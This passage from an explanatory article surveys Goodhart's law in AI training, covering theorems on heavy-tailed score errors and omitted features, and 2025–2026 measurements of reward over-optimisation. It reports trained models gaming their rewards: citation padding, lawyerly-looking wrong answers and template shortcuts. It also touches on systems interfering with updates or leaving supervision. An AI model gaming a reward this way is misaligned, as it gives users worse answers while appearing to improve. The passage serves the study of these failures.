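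Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose errors are independent of true values, and options are accepted only if their scores pass a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of accepted options back to that of options picked at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the true values have no upper limit, the accepted options' average true value rises without limit.

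They also examined the usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a system's behaviour has moved from its starting point and is 0 if nothing has changed. Picking the best of N answers gives a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. The penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose one in a million of a chatbot's answers is worthless but scores 10,000. If training raises this to one in a thousand, the average score rises by 10 while the KL divergence is only about 0.006, even though the other 999 answers in every 1,000 are no better than before.

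Kwa and colleagues prove that such behaviour is possible, but not that training will lead to it. When they tested two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. For the more capable model, they searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. Using it for 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised average reward by less than 0.03. The guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of true value. The researchers expect this to be false in practice, and it is certainly false on the hospital ward.

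### When a missing feature leads to disaster

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when omitting a feature from the score must lead to a bad outcome. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the score includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, an optimiser can lower it and use the freed resources to raise the score. So if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum.

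That isn't necessarily a disaster. For the true value to end up below any level one cares to name, two further conditions must hold:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to every attribute are enough for this, given some technical conditions.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

The ward meets the first condition but not the second, because conversation can't fall below zero hours and the loss can't exceed 29%. With logarithms in place of square roots, the true value would fall without limit as conversation approached zero. If the true value were a + b, there would be no diminishing returns and every split would be worth 100. The theorem also assumes that the score never changes and that the optimiser raises it as high as possible.

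Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about people's values a score must contain to be safe in the hands of a very capable optimiser. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two reference points. The better one is what a system achieves if it knows nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The worse one is what a highly capable system achieves when it pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. Their theorem gives the minimum information as

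bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × gap

Attainability is the chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. The gap is a KL divergence between the threshold and the worse reference point. If the threshold is 0.5 and the worse point is about 0.01, the gap is 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the score must contain at least 2.3 million bits about what people value. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the score requires at least 2.3 million comparisons.

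The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is the most extreme way for values to depend on fine detail. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar outcomes that share one value, and argue that grouping helps little because when one outcome is unattainable, similar ones tend to be too. That is plausible for small groups, but a group as broad as "the power stays on" is nearly always attainable, and the bound for such groups shrinks to a few bits. The danger in their model therefore depends on how finely human values divide up the possible outcomes.

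The same paper proves that a score with very little information can still do some good if its optimiser is weak enough. The reference points also help explain why omitted features tend to start at good levels. In the examples in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), past human activity has already improved the world, and a catastrophe is an AI system undoing those improvements. Likewise, the ward had 50 hours of conversation because staff had chosen to spend their time that way.

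### Pursuing details that don't matter

An analyst who mistakes noise for a value gives the optimiser something worthless to pursue. Suppose a reward model has accidentally learned to add 0.1 for each citation in an answer, and a correct answer otherwise scores 2 more than a wrong one. Answers in the training data have at most five citations, so citations add at most 0.5, which is too little for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one. But a chatbot that learns to give 25 citations gains 2.5, more than the 2 it would gain by being correct.

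*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a model trained to answer legal questions. Its training reward rose, but its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. An index of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

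Even a small mistaken reward can dominate if the system can collect it repeatedly. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the score gives an intermediate goal a twentieth of the reward for the final goal. After reaching the final goal, the system must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If that wait takes 1,000 steps, a final reward of 20 averages 0.02 per step, while staying at the intermediate goal gives 1 per step, so the system stays there and never reaches the final goal. Miriam, who got a flu vaccine only to avoid flu, would have the same problem with an assistant that had learned to value vaccinations for their own sake.

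### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most measurements of over-optimisation follow a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. A large "gold" model stands in for human judges. Researchers train a smaller proxy model on its labels, then optimise the proxy's score while tracking the gold score. In their experiments, the gold score rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, then levelled off or fell.

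Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern in chatbots trained on checklists. For each question, an AI judge checked the answer against a list of criteria, such as "uses clear language", and the share of criteria met was the reward. Every 20 training steps, a stronger AI judge graded answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's scores kept rising to 72%.

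The researchers then tried removing a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so the chatbot couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for their largest model.

| Questions | Training | Peak score | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical | About half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
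| Science | All criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a constant bias could not make one score fall while the other rises, but a stronger judge whose errors changed as the answers changed could. They therefore also looked at which criteria the cheap judge wrongly marked as met. These mistakes suggested that the chatbot had learned template-like shortcuts.

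According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), optimising an imperfect score can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, as well as a rise followed by a fall. A score that is too high by the same amount for every answer does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

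A proxy's accuracy on existing data is a poor guide to what happens when a system optimises it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to compare short stories, then used the judges to train story-writing models. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often than judges that only named a winner. But the models trained with the simpler judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. They also lost less of their peak rating by the end of training, an average of 60 points, compared with 130 for the others.

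In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best-rated version of the writer began with the same line. Any one of those stories may have been good, but comparing two stories at a time doesn't reveal that the other thousand start the same way. Variety across stories was an omitted feature, like novelty in the fragility argument. Raychev and colleagues also used a different AI judge to compare the two kinds of writers, and the simpler judges' writers won only 42 of 80 comparisons. Their advantage may therefore be partly specific to the gold model.

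Random noise in the training labels seems to do much less damage. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much optimisation can improve the average answer:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Picking the best of 1,000 options gives K = 5.9, so with σ = 1 and plenty of data the ceiling is 3.4. In the earlier example, picking by perfect scores reached 3.24. Once the amount of data sets the limit, raising K by 1 is worthwhile only with about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

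They tested the predicted effect of M with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model. In one version, they drew the labels from the logistic rule, which reversed 33.6% of them. The square root of ln M still explained about 95% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 97–99% without noise. This agrees with the example of 1,000 noisy scores. However, the proxies received the same text as the gold model, so the experiment provides little evidence about features that a proxy can't represent.

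If the gold model and the proxy both lack a feature that people care about, both scores can rise while people get something worse. An overall score can also hide a particular failure. *CriticHack* (2026) found that simulated robots' success rate rose while one kind of mistake became more common.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used ratings from people instead. If *d* is the KL divergence, they predict the improvement in human ratings as

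gain ≈ A√d + Bd

A is √2 times the covariance between the score and the human ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the score. B describes how the gain curves as optimisation continues. With A = 1 and B = −1, the predicted gain at *d* = 0.10 is 0.22, compared with 0.32 from the A term alone. Two scores can correlate equally well with human ratings but have different values of B, because B also depends on whether items with unusually high or low scores are better than average, and on how lopsided the distribution of scores is.

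The researchers estimated both numbers from several people's ratings of the same items, then predicted the gains on other items. For summaries, translations and stories, these predictions were better than those from A alone or from the reliability of the ratings alone. But they tested the formula only up to *d* = 0.10, and even picking the better of two answers has a *d* of 0.19. Developers could use the formula to spot a bad score early, but it doesn't show where strong optimisation leads.

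### Remedies and their costs

The table compares the benefits and drawbacks of four remedies in the hospital ward example. It gives the final true value for a ward that starts with an even split between treatment and conversation, which is already the best split, and for a ward that starts with 10 hours of treatment and 90 of conversation.

| Remedy | Start at 50/50 | Start at 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
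| None | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Keep conversation at its current hours | 14.14 | 12.65 |
| Move at most 10 hours | 14.07 | 13.42 |
| Assume a 50% chance that conversation matters | 13.42 | 13.42 |
| Assume a 10% chance that conversation matters | 10.95 | 10.95 |
| Ask again as the hours change | 14.14 | 14.14 |

**Keeping the omitted feature fixed** satisfies the condition for treating it as random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the attributes the score omits stay fixed, and the score values the other attributes correctly at those levels, every gain in the score is a real gain. But this rules out some good changes, as on the second ward, and a feature nobody has thought of is hard to hold fixed. Researchers have tried limiting a system's overall impact on the world instead, but that restricts useful changes along with harmful ones.

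**Penalties for leaving familiar cases** don't require a list of features, but the right strength is hard to choose. When Raychev and colleagues varied the strength, the peak gold rating was 1,122 with the weakest penalty and about 380 with the strongest. A developer who chose the strongest to be safe would have lost most of the improvement. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. But as the example of the worthless answer showed, a small KL divergence gives little protection against rare, enormous errors.

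**Uncertainty over value functions** means keeping several possible value functions and weighting them by how likely they are. This approach helps little if the true value function gets a low weight, and not at all if that function is left out. On the ward, for example, a 10% chance that conversation matters preserves only one hour of it.

Uncertainty can do more if it leads the system to consult someone. When two value functions differ on whether to cut conversation, the question is worth asking. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people sometimes make mistakes, an AI system will remain under their supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want. A system that is certain has nothing to learn from a person's answer and may expect that answer to be wrong. Representing uncertainty does not guarantee that the system will remain under supervision, however, and each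 question takes up someone's time.

**Asking again** means updating the score as the world changes. On the second ward, someone who can name only one feature at a time would first ask for more treatment, because an extra hour adds most there, and would stop when the hours were evenly split, because an extra hour would then be worth the same in either place. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this reaches the best possible outcome if the person always names the attributes where resources do the most and the least good, and the system holds the others fixed. The person has to notice changes and respond before they go too far, and the system must not interfere with the updates.

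With reward models, asking again means collecting new comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers and retraining. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before. New comparisons also reflect only what annotators can see in the answers they compare, so they would not have exposed the repeated opening line.

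How much these costs are worth paying depends on whether people care about the feature and on how the analyst has modelled it:

| | Modelled as a value | Modelled as noise |
|---|---|---|
| **People care about it** | The optimiser protects or increases it. The analyst needs enough data to estimate its weight. | The model is right on average while the feature keeps its usual distribution. If the optimiser can gain by changing it, the loss can grow without limit. |
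| **People don't care about it** | The optimiser spends resources on it. The waste is small if the feature can't vary much and large if it can. | The model is correct. Chosen options still tend to disappoint, but selection helps unless the errors have a heavy tail. |
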